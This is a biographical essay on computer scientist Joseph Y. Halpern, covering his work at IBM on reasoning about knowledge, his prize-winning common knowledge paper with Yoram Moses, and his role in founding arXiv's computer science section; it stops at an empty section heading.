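# Joseph Y. Halpern (1953–2026): a career from Harvard and IBM to Cornell

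## Training in mathematics and the years at IBM, 1975–1996

Joseph Y. Halpern (1953–2026) was a computer scientist who, with a small group of colleagues, worked out how to reason mathematically about what people and machines know. He spent fourteen years at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, California, and then almost thirty at Cornell University, where he was still a professor when he died on 13 February 2026. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile *Joseph Y. Halpern* credits him with bringing reasoning about knowledge into the study of computing. Engineers now use such reasoning to verify that complex distributed systems (computers that cooperate only by exchanging messages) behave correctly.

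### From the logic of programs to IBM

Halpern earned a BSc in mathematics from the University of Toronto in 1975. He then spent two years in Ghana as head of the mathematics department at Bawku Secondary School. He held the post through Canadian University Services Overseas, according to Bangs Funeral Home's obituary *Joseph Y Halpern* (2026). He received his PhD in mathematics from Harvard in 1981.

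The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Joseph Yehuda Halpern* lists two advisers, Gerald Sacks and Albert Meyer. Sacks was a mathematical logician with a joint professorship at MIT and Harvard. Meyer was a computer scientist at MIT, and his curriculum vitae lists one academic year, 1978–79, as a visiting professor at Harvard. Halpern's papers from this period are about the logic of programs, an interest his advisers shared. Work in this field uses formal languages to state and prove what a program does.

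In *Axiomatic Definitions of Programming Languages*, Meyer and Halpern (1980) asked whether before-and-after assertions can determine what a program means. A typical assertion is that if P holds when the program starts, and the program halts, then Q holds at the end. They proved that such assertions can determine the meaning of program schemes (programs whose basic operations have no fixed interpretation), even when P and Q come from first-order predicate calculus, a language of limited expressive power.

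His other subject was dynamic logic, in which one can state that running a given program may lead to a state where some fact is true. In *Finite Models for Deterministic Propositional Dynamic Logic*, Ben-Ari, Halpern and Pnueli dealt with the case where each basic step of a program has at most one outcome. They showed that if a formula of length n can be true, it is true in some model with no more than about n²·4ⁿ states. They also gave a procedure for deciding whether a formula can be true, which takes time exponential in n and matches a known lower bound. They dismissed an earlier, much slower procedure as impractical. The models in this paper are sets of states, with arrows from each state to those a program can reach from it. Halpern's later models of knowledge have the same structure, but the arrows have a different meaning.

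After a year as a visiting scientist at MIT, he joined IBM in 1982. His laboratory there was named the Almaden Research Center only later, although biographical notes, including AbeBooks' *Joseph Y. Halpern*, usually give that as the place he joined. The curriculum vitae of his colleague Moshe Vardi lists "IBM Research Laboratory, San Jose" for 1983–84 and Almaden from September 1985.

Vardi, whose doctorate was on relational database theory, came to the laboratory as a visitor in 1983, joined the permanent staff in 1985 and stayed until 1993. Ronald Fagin was the third member of the group. By 1984 Fagin, Halpern and Vardi had written a paper together on models of knowledge, and they kept collaborating on papers into the 1990s.

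IBM funded this work partly because of how it organised its research. It had a Department of Mathematics and Related Computer Science at Almaden, where from 1989 Vardi managed four groups: discrete mathematics, foundations of computer science, functional languages and system fundamentals. Logicians there shared a department with language designers and systems researchers, and Halpern worked on their kinds of problem too. With Danny Dolev and H. R. Strong, he studied under what conditions the computers in a network can keep their clocks in step. The work on knowledge was also presented as a tool for designing systems with many interacting parts. IBM evidently accepted this, since in March 1987 it gave Vardi an Outstanding Innovation Award for "Theory of Knowledge". Halpern received two Outstanding Innovation Awards.

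### The possible-worlds model

Epistemic logic is a formal language for statements about what someone knows or believes. The IBM group used the possible-worlds model to define when such statements are true. In this model, an agent knows a fact if it holds in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. In a card game, for example, a player cannot at first distinguish between deals that give her the same hand. As she sees other players' cards, she can rule out some of those deals and so knows more.

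*A Model for Knowledge*, a chapter of the textbook that Halpern later wrote with Fagin, Vardi and Yoram Moses, has a small example with two agents, three situations and one fact, that it is sunny in San Francisco. The agents could be Ann and Ben. Ann sits in a windowless room and has a friend who sometimes telephones when it is sunny, and never otherwise. Ben is outdoors and can see the weather, but does not know whether Ann's telephone has rung.

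| Situation | Weather | Call to Ann | Ann considers possible | Ben considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | sunny | no | s, t | s, u |
| t | not sunny | no | s, t | t |
| u | sunny | yes | u | s, u |

Suppose s is the actual situation. Ann does not know that it is sunny, because she cannot rule out t. Ben knows it, because it is sunny in both s and u. Ann knows that Ben knows what the weather is, because he knows it in both s and t, so she knows that she could find out by asking him. But Ben does not know that Ann doesn't know the weather, because he cannot rule out u, where she has had her call.

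The weather is the same in s and u, but they are separate situations because Ann knows the weather in one and not in the other. A situation includes what the agents can and cannot distinguish, as well as the plain facts.

In symbols, Kᵢφ ("agent i knows φ") is true at s exactly when φ is true at every situation that i cannot distinguish from s. The group usually required indistinguishability to be an equivalence relation. This means that every situation is indistinguishable from itself, that the relation holds in both directions, and that if s is indistinguishable from t and t from u, then s is indistinguishable from u. Because the first condition ensures that agents always consider the actual situation possible, they cannot know a falsehood. The other two conditions ensure that agents who know something know that they know it, and that agents who don't know something know that they don't.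 Logicians call the resulting system S5.

These ideas began outside computing. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka was the first to propose a logic of knowledge and belief of this type, in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* (Pacuit 2012). He used "model sets", which are consistent sets of sentences, rather than possible worlds as such, according to the textbook *Possible Worlds* (2003). The Blog of the APA's *Early Career Research Spotlight* (2016) draws a parallel with game theory, where the idea also appeared, independently of computing, in the work of the economist Robert Aumann.

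The computer scientists interpreted the model in a new way. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) treat the agents as components of a machine, sensors or robots. Each component has a local state, such as the contents of its memory. A global state consists of all the local states together with the state of the environment. A component knows a fact in one global state if the fact holds in every global state where that component has the same local state. The design of the system therefore determines which situations an agent can tell apart, whereas in a philosopher's model someone has to stipulate them.

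Knowledge in this sense is something the designer ascribes to a component, which need not be able to answer questions about what it "knows". The designer can still use the notion to ask whether a processor has enough information to act safely.

The new reading also raised a question that had no reason to arise in the older logic, namely whether a real system can reach every state of knowledge that S5 permits. Fagin and colleagues start with a state that a system apparently cannot reach. Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that if p is true, Bob knows it, and if p is false, Bob does not know whether it is true. S5 permits this state. But suppose that Alice and Bob are robots that first observe nature and then talk, honestly and without forgetting anything. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice "I don't know p", and she would conclude that p is false. Yet neither would have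 had any information about p to begin with, and two such robots cannot discover a fact about nature merely by talking. So p must be true. Alice can follow this reasoning herself, so she knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not know whether it is true.

Now let p be "the line between us is working". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob knows p, but Alice does not, because she has had no reply. She knows that if the line is down, Bob cannot tell a dead line from her silence. The argument had ruled out this state of knowledge. It fails because it relied on a message from Bob that a dead line could not deliver.

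The general result is that the right axioms for knowledge depend on the machine. S5 is incomplete and needs extra axioms if components never forget, start from observations of their environment and communicate without interference from it. S5 is enough if components can forget or if the environment can disrupt the system. This was an advance on borrowing the philosophers' axioms and assuming that they fitted.

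Since systems change over time, a logic for them needs words such as "eventually" and "always" as well. Halpern worked on this temporal logic with E. Allen Emerson in the first half of the 1980s. Their best-known joint paper (*Journal of the ACM*, January 1986, according to MIT CSAIL's listing) addressed a dispute over whether to treat time as a single line or as a tree of possible futures. They defined a language, CTL*, that can express both kinds of statement, which let researchers compare the two views within one formalism.

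### Logical omniscience and awareness

In the possible-worlds model, agents know every logical consequence of what they know, however long the proof. Philosophers and computer scientists call this awkward result logical omniscience. Suppose an agent knows φ, and ψ follows logically from φ. Then φ is true in every situation the agent considers possible, so ψ is too, and the agent knows ψ.

Under the designer's notion of knowledge, an agent who knows that the number on a card is 8,051 also knows that it is 83 × 97, because arithmetic does not change from one situation to another. This is tolerable for the designer's notion because the information is in the agent's local state, but it is a poor description of a person, or of a program that has to work out the factors before it can use them.

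Fagin and Halpern proposed a remedy in "Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning", which Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Joseph Y. Halpern* lists as a 1985 conference paper and a full-length 1987 journal article. They gave each agent an awareness set for each situation, containing the sentences the agent is aware of. An agent implicitly believes or knows a sentence if it is true in all the situations the agent considers possible. To believe or know it explicitly, the agent must also have the sentence in its awareness set. If "the number is 83 × 97" is not in the set, the agent does not explicitly know the factors.

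The remedy works, but the model does not determine which sentences belong in an awareness set. The person building the model has to choose them, and can reproduce almost any pattern of ignorance by leaving out the right ones, which makes it hard to call the result an explanation. With no restrictions on the set, an agent may explicitly know "p and q" but not "q and p".

Adding restrictions on awareness brings back some of the omniscience. Suppose that anyone aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts. Then an agent who explicitly knows both φ and that φ implies ψ must explicitly know ψ. If awareness instead covers everything one can say in a certain vocabulary, the agent knows every consequence expressible in that vocabulary, so anyone with the vocabulary of arithmetic can again factor 8,051 at sight. Awareness seems a good account of people who lack a concept, but a much less convincing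 one of people who have the concept and haven't done the calculation.

In 1994 Halpern, Moses and Vardi published a different approach from awareness, called algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows what its own algorithm can compute. The group's textbook presents awareness alongside several alternatives, including models with logically impossible worlds.

### TARK, the textbook and the Stanford students

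The first conference on Theoretical Aspects of Reasoning about Knowledge (TARK) took place in March 1986. It is now called Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge and takes place every two years. Halpern edited the first proceedings and wrote the opening survey. Computational Complexity's *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026) calls him the driving force behind the conference. The group edited four of the first five volumes of proceedings, with Halpern, Vardi, Moses and Fagin editing one each.

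TARK brought in philosophers and economists as well as computer scientists. At the 1998 meeting, for example, participants debated the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each can end the game or pass. A rational player who reasons backwards from the last move ends the game at once. But that reasoning requires the first player to consider what the second would do after a pass, which is already an irrational move, so why assume that the second player will be rational next time? Someone replied that mathematicians likewise assume that the square root of two is rational in order to derive a contradiction, and was told that the square root of two, unlike a player, does not choose to be irrational.

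Halpern was comfortable in this company. The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026) repeats his account of a talk he gave to Princeton's economics department. He said he had introduced himself as a mathematician by degree who called himself a computer scientist and had come to discuss a subject studied mainly by philosophers.

As a student around 1970, the logician Johan van Benthem thought epistemic logic was "an industrial variation on basic modal logic". TARK was the first outside influence that changed his mind. Reasoning about several agents at once had played no part in the philosophers' original motivation, but it suited networks of processors very well. Van Benthem credits Halpern and his colleagues with making the subject respectable, and adds that many philosophers left the field at the same point because they felt engineers had taken it over.

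Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) begin their textbook, *Reasoning about Knowledge*, with puzzles and the possible-worlds model. They then cover distributed systems, programs that act on what they know, and common knowledge (a fact that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end), the subject of Halpern and Moses's prize-winning paper. Much of the material came from a course Halpern taught at Stanford University in most years from 1984 to 1994 and from Moses's teaching at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. In the preface, they thank students who kept finding misprints and wondered whether the book would ever be finished. They give special thanks to Daphne Koller, who proofread a late draft and suggested improvements to every chapter.

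Koller was one of Halpern's doctoral students. IBM granted no degrees, so those he supervised in these years took theirs at Stanford. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists four:

- Yoram Moses (1986), with a thesis called *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*
- Adam Grove (1992), who wrote on epistemic logic for several agents
- Daphne Koller (1994)
- Nir Friedman (1997), who finished after Halpern had left for Cornell

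It lists Halpern as an adviser to all four, and as the only adviser to Moses and Grove. Koller also calls him her PhD adviser in a tribute reprinted in Market Design's *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026).

With Grove, Koller and Fahiem Bacchus, Halpern extended the possible-worlds model from knowledge to degrees of belief. For example, a person may know that 90 per cent of patients with certain symptoms have hepatitis, and that Eric has those symptoms. To work out how strongly that person should believe that Eric has hepatitis, the four proposed counting all the worlds that fit what the person knows, treating them as equally likely, and taking the share in which he has it. Here the answer is 0.9, as one would hope.

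## The prize-winning paper on common knowledge with Yoram Moses

The paper that later won Halpern two major prizes was joint work with his Stanford doctoral student Yoram Moses. Moses had taken a mathematics degree at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1981. The Formal Reasoning Group's *Formal Reasoning and Common Lisp* (1985) lists him as a member of John McCarthy's artificial intelligence group, working on "the relation of knowledge and computation". IBM supported Moses with a student associateship and a fellowship. (Nils Nilsson of Stanford officially co-advised the thesis, though the Mathematics Genealogy Project leaves him out.)

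In his thesis, *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1986), Moses traces the original motivation to conversations with Danny Dolev, with whom Halpern had studied clock synchronisation. Moses adds that he did all the writing himself and that none of the theorems was due to his collaborators alone.

Halpern and Moses presented the first version at a conference on distributed computing in Vancouver in August 1984. Within about a year, Fischer and Immerman had taken up its ideas in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems* (1985), though they complained that the paper was informal. By March 1986, when Moses submitted his thesis, he and Halpern had a formal model and had sent a longer version to the *Journal of the ACM*. The journal published it in 1990. By then Moses was at the Weizmann Institute.

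*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) starts from the way engineers talk. A designer will say that once the sender has an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can discard its copy. Yet formal proofs about such systems did not mention knowledge, and Halpern and Moses wanted to include it, using the possible-worlds model.

### From "everyone knows" to common knowledge

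For a group of agents and a fact φ, Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ. E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and in general Eᵏ⁺¹φ means that everyone knows Eᵏφ. The fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if Eᵏφ holds for every k.

A group can also have weaker states of knowledge. Only one member may know φ, or no member may know it even though their combined knowledge implies it, as when one knows ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ. Halpern and Moses call the second state distributed knowledge, and they describe communication as moving a group from such states towards common knowledge. If all the processors read the same shared memory, and know only what is in it, the levels are all the same. In a network where each processor has its own memory, the levels are all different, and the differences affect what the processors can do.

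An old puzzle about muddy children illustrates the point. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children are truthful, reason perfectly and answer at the same time.

Alice and Bob already know what the father tells them, since each can see a muddy forehead. Both say no the first time he asks and yes the second time. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have known from the father's announcement that he was the muddy one. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way from her answer.

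Without the announcement, they would keep saying no forever. Alice could learn nothing from Bob's first "no", because he would have said it even if her forehead were clean. In that case he would have seen no mud and had no reason to think that anyone was muddy.

So the announcement changed what the children knew about each other. Let m be the fact that at least one child is muddy. Before the announcement, everyone knows m (Em), but not everyone knows that everyone knows it (E²m), because Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would not know m. Afterwards m is common knowledge. It would not have helped if the father had told each child privately.

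Here m is the fact that at least one child is muddy, and Eᵏm is the statement formed by putting "everyone knows that" k times before m. With k muddy children, Eᵏ⁻¹m holds before the father speaks, but the muddy children need Eᵏm to work out that they are muddy. The father's announcement supplies every level of knowledge at once, although the puzzle needs only this finite level. The muddy children then say yes the kth time he asks.

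### Two generals and a messenger

In the coordinated attack problem, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will be defeated. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross the valley and may get lost or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time. The problem is to work out how long the generals need to arrange an attack.

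General A sends B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, and will not risk attacking alone. B therefore sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. A must now acknowledge the acknowledgement, which leaves A with the same doubt B just had.

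A proof by induction shows that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. If no messages are delivered, B has never heard of the plan, so the two cannot attack together. Now suppose that k delivered messages are never enough, but that some plan succeeds with k + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had been lost. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general would then attack too, without having received it. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

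Halpern and Moses then explain the failure in terms of knowledge. Suppose the generals had a plan that worked, and each decided what to do from what he had seen and the time on his clock. If A attacks, he would also attack in every situation he cannot tell apart from the actual one. Because the plan works, B attacks in all those situations too. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument, so does B. This holds whenever they attack, and they attack in every situation that either considers possible, so each also knows that the other knows, and so on through every level. Attacking together therefore requires common knowledge of the attack.

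Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. The generals can reach any finite level if the messenger keeps getting through, but no finite level is enough for them to coordinate an attack.

### When a group cannot gain common knowledge

The general theorem is that where messages may fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it. The proof relies on the fact that when something is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is. So if one member has seen exactly the same things in two situations, a given fact is common knowledge in both or in neither. Deleting the last message anyone received therefore leaves common knowledge unchanged, because some member other than the recipient has seen the same things whether or not it arrived. The same is true of deleting the message before it, and so on until none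 are left. In the generals' case, there is no attack if no message arrives, so there is no common knowledge of one. Messages therefore cannot make an attack common knowledge, and the generals never attack, however many messages get through.

The theorem still allows common knowledge of facts that do not depend on messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

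The same proof shows that common knowledge cannot be gained in systems where every message arrives but may take any length of time. Even a strict time limit may not be enough. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, and a message from R2 to D2 that takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, as both of them know. R2 must wait ε seconds after sending the message before it can be sure that D2 has it. D2 cannot tell how long the message took, so it must wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it arrived. R2 must allow for the later possible arrival, so it has to wait 2ε seconds after sending to be sure that D2 knows this. Every further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the processors never reach it, even if ε is a nanosecond and they gain a billion levels each second.

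Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) argue in *Common knowledge revisited* that the obstacle to gaining common knowledge is the need for simultaneity, not the infinite number of levels. In a system where each agent has only finitely many possible states, common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough k, as Fischer and Immerman had shown, but the agents still cannot gain it. A fact cannot be common knowledge for one member of a group before it is for the others, so all of them must change state at the same instant. R2 and D2 could do this if every message took exactly ε seconds, or if they shared a clock and R2 wrote the time of sending in the message.

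In practical systems, there is always some slight uncertainty about when each machine started and how long a message takes. Halpern and Moses proved that under such uncertainty, agents can neither gain nor lose common knowledge. The result also applies to people. The children do not all take in their father's sentence at exactly the same instant, so strictly speaking it never becomes common knowledge among them. Yet people make agreements every day, and agreements seem to require common knowledge. Economists and computer scientists now call this the Halpern–Moses paradox.

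### The paper's answer to the paradox

Halpern and Moses reply first that most coordination does not have to be simultaneous. They describe common knowledge as a state the children enter, in which every child knows both that someone is muddy and that they are all in that state, rather than as infinitely many facts learned one by one. Replacing "every child knows" with a weaker condition gives weaker kinds of common knowledge, which real systems can attain.

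| Kind of common knowledge | When each agent knows | Enough for | What the system must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | At the same instant | Simultaneous action | A moment at which all agents change state together |
| Within ε | Within ε seconds of one another | Actions at most ε seconds apart | Messages that reach everyone within ε seconds of one another |
| Eventual | At some time, with no limit | Actions that everyone takes sooner or later | Messages that always arrive in the end |
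| Timestamped | At the same reading on their own clocks | Actions tied to a clock reading or a numbered phase | Known limits on delivery times and on how far clocks differ |

If the messenger were certain to arrive within an hour, for instance, General A could send the order and attack at once, and General B could attack on receiving it, at most an hour later. Timestamped common knowledge suits the many protocols that run in phases, where every processor needs to know a result at the end of, say, its own phase three, even if the processors finish that phase at different times.

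Under the weaker ε version of common knowledge, everyone may come to know φ and then its opposite within the same short interval, if φ changes from true to false during it. This does not matter for a fact such as "the message was sent", which stays true.

They also don't help the original generals. As long as the messenger may never arrive, no plan can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. If the messenger is likely enough to get through, the generals can make a joint attack very likely, which would probably be enough for real generals.

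The second reply is that agents can often safely act as if they had common knowledge. They can do so when nothing they ever observe could contradict that assumption, a condition Halpern and Moses call internal knowledge consistency. The children, for example, will never discover that one of them understood the father a few milliseconds late. Fagin and colleagues turned this condition into a test for choosing a model. If each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process a sentence, they still give the right answers, provided that none of them hears another's answer before giving their own. In that case, a simpler model in which they all hear the father at once is good enough, though it would not be if they had to answer at exactly the same instant.

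This second reply seems the better account of everyday agreements, since people who shake hands think they have common knowledge rather than a weaker substitute. It also means that whether a group has common knowledge depends partly on how finely the person modelling the group divides time.

### What was new

Others had introduced both common knowledge and the generals' problem before Halpern and Moses wrote about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Morris Friedell with the first mathematical analysis of common knowledge, in a 1967 report, and David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis argued that a convention, such as stopping at a red light, has to be common knowledge among those who follow it. The economist Robert Aumann gave his own definition in terms of sets in 1976. Halpern and Moses cite Aumann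 but not Lewis, and Halpern and his co-authors corrected this omission in 1996.

Jim Gray posed the generals' problem in 1978, in notes on database systems, and Yechiam Yemini and Danny Cohen published a detailed proof in 1979 that it has no solution. Their proof compares many scenarios without mentioning knowledge, and they remarked that such arguments would be shorter and more convincing with proper formal tools. Halpern and Moses supplied those tools and used them to prove a much more general theorem. While Lewis had been interested in what conventions require, Halpern and Moses asked whether a group that lacks common knowledge can get it by exchanging messages.

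The paper in turn influenced economics. In 1989, Aumann wrote a manuscript on what he called the Halpern-Moses problem, and *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) cites several later discussions by economists.

### The Gödel and Dijkstra prizes

Halpern and Moses received the Gödel Prize, which recognizes outstanding journal articles in theoretical computer science, in 1997. According to the citation in SIGACT's *1997 Gödel Prize* (1999), their key insight was that researchers' informal talk of agents "knowing" things could be made mathematically rigorous. The committee called the paper "an ideal to which all papers in theoretical computer science should aspire", praised its clarity, and pointed to its effect on artificial intelligence and on security, where cryptographic protocols depend on who knows what.

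The Dijkstra Prize is for papers on the principles of distributed computing whose importance has been evident for at least ten years. Halpern and Moses received it in 2009, a quarter of a century after the Vancouver conference. In EATCS's *Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2009), the committee cited the theorem about unreliable messages, the hierarchy of levels, and the model of knowledge, which by then was standard in several fields. It acknowledged that common knowledge was an older idea but credited the paper with identifying its role in distributed systems. It added that the theorem had become folklore and that many people cite it without having read the paper.

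The committee also said that excitement about the paper played a central part in bringing about TARK. It said researchers had long used the framework mainly to prove that certain tasks were impossible. Later they also used it to design new distributed algorithms, starting from what each processor needs to know before it acts.

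## The move to Cornell and the founding of arXiv's computer science section

Halpern left IBM in 1996 to become a professor of computer science at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. In 1997 he became editor-in-chief of the Association for Computing Machinery's *Journal of the ACM*, which had published his paper with Moses. Until 2003, he decided which papers met what he called its "rather stringent standards". In 1997 he also took on the job of planning an archive where computer scientists could post papers without peer review. He chaired his department from 2010 to 2014, according to The Cornell Daily Sun.

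The Computing Research Repository (CoRR), the computer science section of arXiv, opened in 1998. arXiv is a free website for preprints, which are research papers made public before or without peer review.

### Three options and a hybrid

In the 1990s, computer scientists posted papers on personal web pages and departmental servers. Readers had no single place to search, and a paper could disappear when a project ended. In May 1997, ACM's Publications Board formed a committee, chaired by Halpern, to consider a central repository. Halpern's *CoRR* lists 21 members, including Jim Gray, who had posed the generals' problem, and Carl Lagoze, a digital library researcher at Cornell.

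The committee could have joined the archive at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg had started in 1991. By August 1998 that archive had over 75,000 papers and a full-time staff. But the committee objected that it had no open interface through which other systems could query it, so nobody else could easily build new services on top of it.

The Networked Computer Science Technical Reference Library (NCSTRL) was a shared search system for the technical reports of more than 100 institutions, and its developers were mostly at Cornell. Its servers all answered the same set of standard requests, defined by a protocol called Dienst. But each server handled only one institution's reports and could not take submissions from outside. Some departments also neglected their servers, which made the whole network seem unreliable.

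The committee chose a hybrid over building a new system, which would have given it exactly what it wanted but required time, money and expertise. Authors would submit papers to Los Alamos through software that physicists had already tested, and the staff there would modify the software to answer Dienst requests. Los Alamos would then appear to NCSTRL readers as one more member of the network.

Halpern and Lagoze write in *The Computing Research Repository* that they rejected a quicker fix, a program that would read the Los Alamos web pages and translate them for NCSTRL, because a cosmetic change to a page could have broken the program and linking further archives would have meant writing more translators. Under the agreed protocol, the Los Alamos server could list its subject areas and their contents, list the versions and formats of a paper, and deliver the one a reader wanted. It could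 not yet search by author or title on request, so another server regularly downloaded the catalogue and searched that.

CoRR opened on 15 September 1998. In *A usage based analysis of CoRR*, Carr, Hitchcock and colleagues (2000) made many criticisms but called CoRR's architects "remarkably prescient", because an international effort to link research archives had since largely adopted its design.

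CoRR was part of the Los Alamos archive, which had changed its software after a series of meetings with the NCSTRL group. But Halpern had written that the committee decided against joining the archive, and a commentator named A. J. van Loon misread this to mean that CoRR was a separate system. In *A response to the commentaries on CoRR*, Halpern wrote "Nothing could be further from the truth!" about this conclusion and van Loon's claim that he had tried in vain to get Los Alamos to cooperate.

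CoRR opened inside the Los Alamos archive, which was then seven years old and was later renamed arXiv. Computational Complexity therefore made a related mistake in 2026 when it described CoRR as "a forerunner of arXiv". The archive had held papers on computational linguistics since 1994, and CoRR absorbed them. Ginsparg took the archive with him to Cornell in 2001, according to Physics Today (2026), so CoRR moved to Halpern's university. On its page *Computer Science archive*, arXiv still welcomes readers to "the Computing Research Repository (CoRR) in arXiv".

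### The founding rules

CoRR divided computing into 33 subject areas, each with a moderator. Authors chose the area for their own papers and could use "Other" for papers that fitted nowhere else. The moderator checked that a paper belonged in its area, but not whether it was good or new. This check was mainly for subscribers, who received an email about every new paper in their area and did not want irrelevant ones.

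The committee had considered using ACM's classification of computing, but its headings matched current research so poorly that moderators for them seemed hard to find. In the end, authors had to choose both a subject area and an ACM heading, and readers could search by either.

Authors kept their copyright, although a journal might later ask them to transfer it. If a publisher required a preprint to be removed, CoRR would withdraw it at the author's request. Halpern asked six major publishers, and none required removal. ACM even let authors post the final journal version, as a two-year experiment to see whether journal sales suffered.

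An author had 24 hours to change or remove a new paper. After that, the version stayed permanently with its submission time, even if the author later posted a better one. The rule protected other researchers. Suppose Bob posts a result and Alice posts an improvement on it. If Bob could then replace his paper with a much stronger one and delete the original, Alice's work would look foolish because readers could not see what she had improved on.

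Anyone could read and download papers. To submit one, an author normally had to be at a university or at a government or industrial research laboratory, and the software checked this from the author's internet domain. Others had to ask and make a minimal case that they did research. Los Alamos had introduced this filter to keep out "crackpot" physics. Halpern suspected that it suited computing less well, but reported that CoRR had not turned away anyone who wanted to submit.

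The rule that caused the most trouble concerned file formats. Many computer scientists wrote their papers in TeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and then converted them to PostScript, a format for printing. CoRR rejected PostScript files made from TeX and required the TeX source instead. Source files were much better for long-term storage because the archive could convert them into later formats.

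Halpern reported "bitter complaints" about submitting TeX source. A PostScript paper was a single file, while a TeX paper could need separate files for its figures, bibliography and custom commands. Authors also feared that source files would make plagiarism easier and expose private comments left in the text. CoRR responded with one script to collect the files and another to remove comments. It also let authors hide the source from readers, though CoRR kept a copy.

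Halpern did not find the fear of plagiarism very convincing, since people could extract the text from PostScript anyway, and physicists had been submitting source files for years. But some string theorists were already used to sharing their source, having emailed one another unpublished TeX manuscripts since 1989, before the archive existed.

### A slow start and its critics

More than 100 papers arrived when CoRR opened, but submissions then fell. In his main article, Halpern gave the rate as slightly under one paper a day and the total as about 1,800. The user interface did not help, since by his account a first submission could easily take over 45 minutes.

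ACM's *Journal of Computer Documentation* printed that article with commentaries in 2000. Carr, Hitchcock, Wendy Hall and Stevan Harnad, who worked on open archives at the University of Southampton, had counted the papers and found only about 1,600. Halpern conceded that this figure was right for December 1999 and that he had added wrongly.

About 1,000 of the 1,600 papers dated from before CoRR opened. The other 600 or so were new, and included papers whose main listing was in physics or mathematics. Carr and colleagues compared these figures with those of the original physics archive, which had 3,700 papers 18 months after its launch and was receiving about 400 a month. They warned against reading too much into the comparison, because some physicists had always circulated preprints, while computer scientists relied on conferences and technical reports. They also compared CoRR's total with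 the 27,000 papers in NCSTRL, which Halpern thought a bit unfair because NCSTRL's papers went back to 1958.

They recommended better promotion, stronger support from sponsors and clearer links with journals. Halpern agreed about promotion. He admitted that ACM, one of the sponsors, had been "somewhat ambivalent" because it worried about its journals, and suggested that it could at least promote CoRR on its website. He was already using his own position to encourage authors submitting papers to the *Journal of the ACM* to do so by posting them on CoRR.

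Carr and colleagues argued that authors' loyalty to journals would keep them away from CoRR unless it clarified its relationship with publishers. They also suspected that its organisers did not fully understand computer scientists. Halpern replied that the committee and the moderators together included almost 50 leading computer scientists. He thought authors stayed away because of ignorance of CoRR, inertia and the poor interface rather than loyalty to journals. He expected little from publishers, most of whom had no interest in working with him.

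He planned to enlarge the archive by bringing in whole collections, so that other authors would follow. He was about to add 60 papers from AT&T and hoped for more than 700 from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. A workshop on nonmonotonic reasoning (reasoning in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions) had just put its proceedings on CoRR. As a result, 66 papers arrived in the first half of March 2000, 50% more than in any full month since the archive's first.

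Van Loon objected to the project as a whole, which he thought premature. He argued that researchers could use unrefereed papers to learn what others were doing but could not treat them as reliable. Halpern replied that this might be true in some fields but not in computer science, where many of the papers he read and cited were still unpublished. He chose them by the author's reputation, colleagues' recommendations, references in other papers and a quick look at the abstract and introduction.

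Halpern's reply relied on a distinction between publication, which meant making a paper public, and certification, which a journal provides by accepting it. Authors want publication so that others can use their work, and certification for jobs and grants. Halpern saw no reason why one institution had to provide both at the same time. A journal could consist only of links to CoRR papers that its editors had approved, and a paper for both economists and computer scientists could be certified by both fields. He also thought certification had modest value, and said that when he accepted a paper for his own journal, the judgement rested largely on two reviewers.

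Van Loon also feared that the 24-hour limit on withdrawing a paper would encourage people to post immature work. Halpern said the limit was meant to discourage this, because an early draft would stay on the archive "as an embarrassing reminder". To show that the limit worked, he had only anecdotes and evidence from Los Alamos that physicists posted few versions of each paper.

Finally, van Loon doubted that CoRR could survive financially and proposed charging for downloads. Halpern thought its best protection was to hold so many papers that researchers could not do without it. Experience so far supports Halpern's view, since arXiv remains free to readers. But it costs much more to run than he expected when he wrote that the basic service did not seem expensive. Physics Today puts its expenses for the 2025 financial year at about $6.7 million.

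Halpern did concede to van Loon that he had sent his article to a journal partly because he was not confident that it would reach the right readers if he only posted it on CoRR.

### From one paper a day to hundreds

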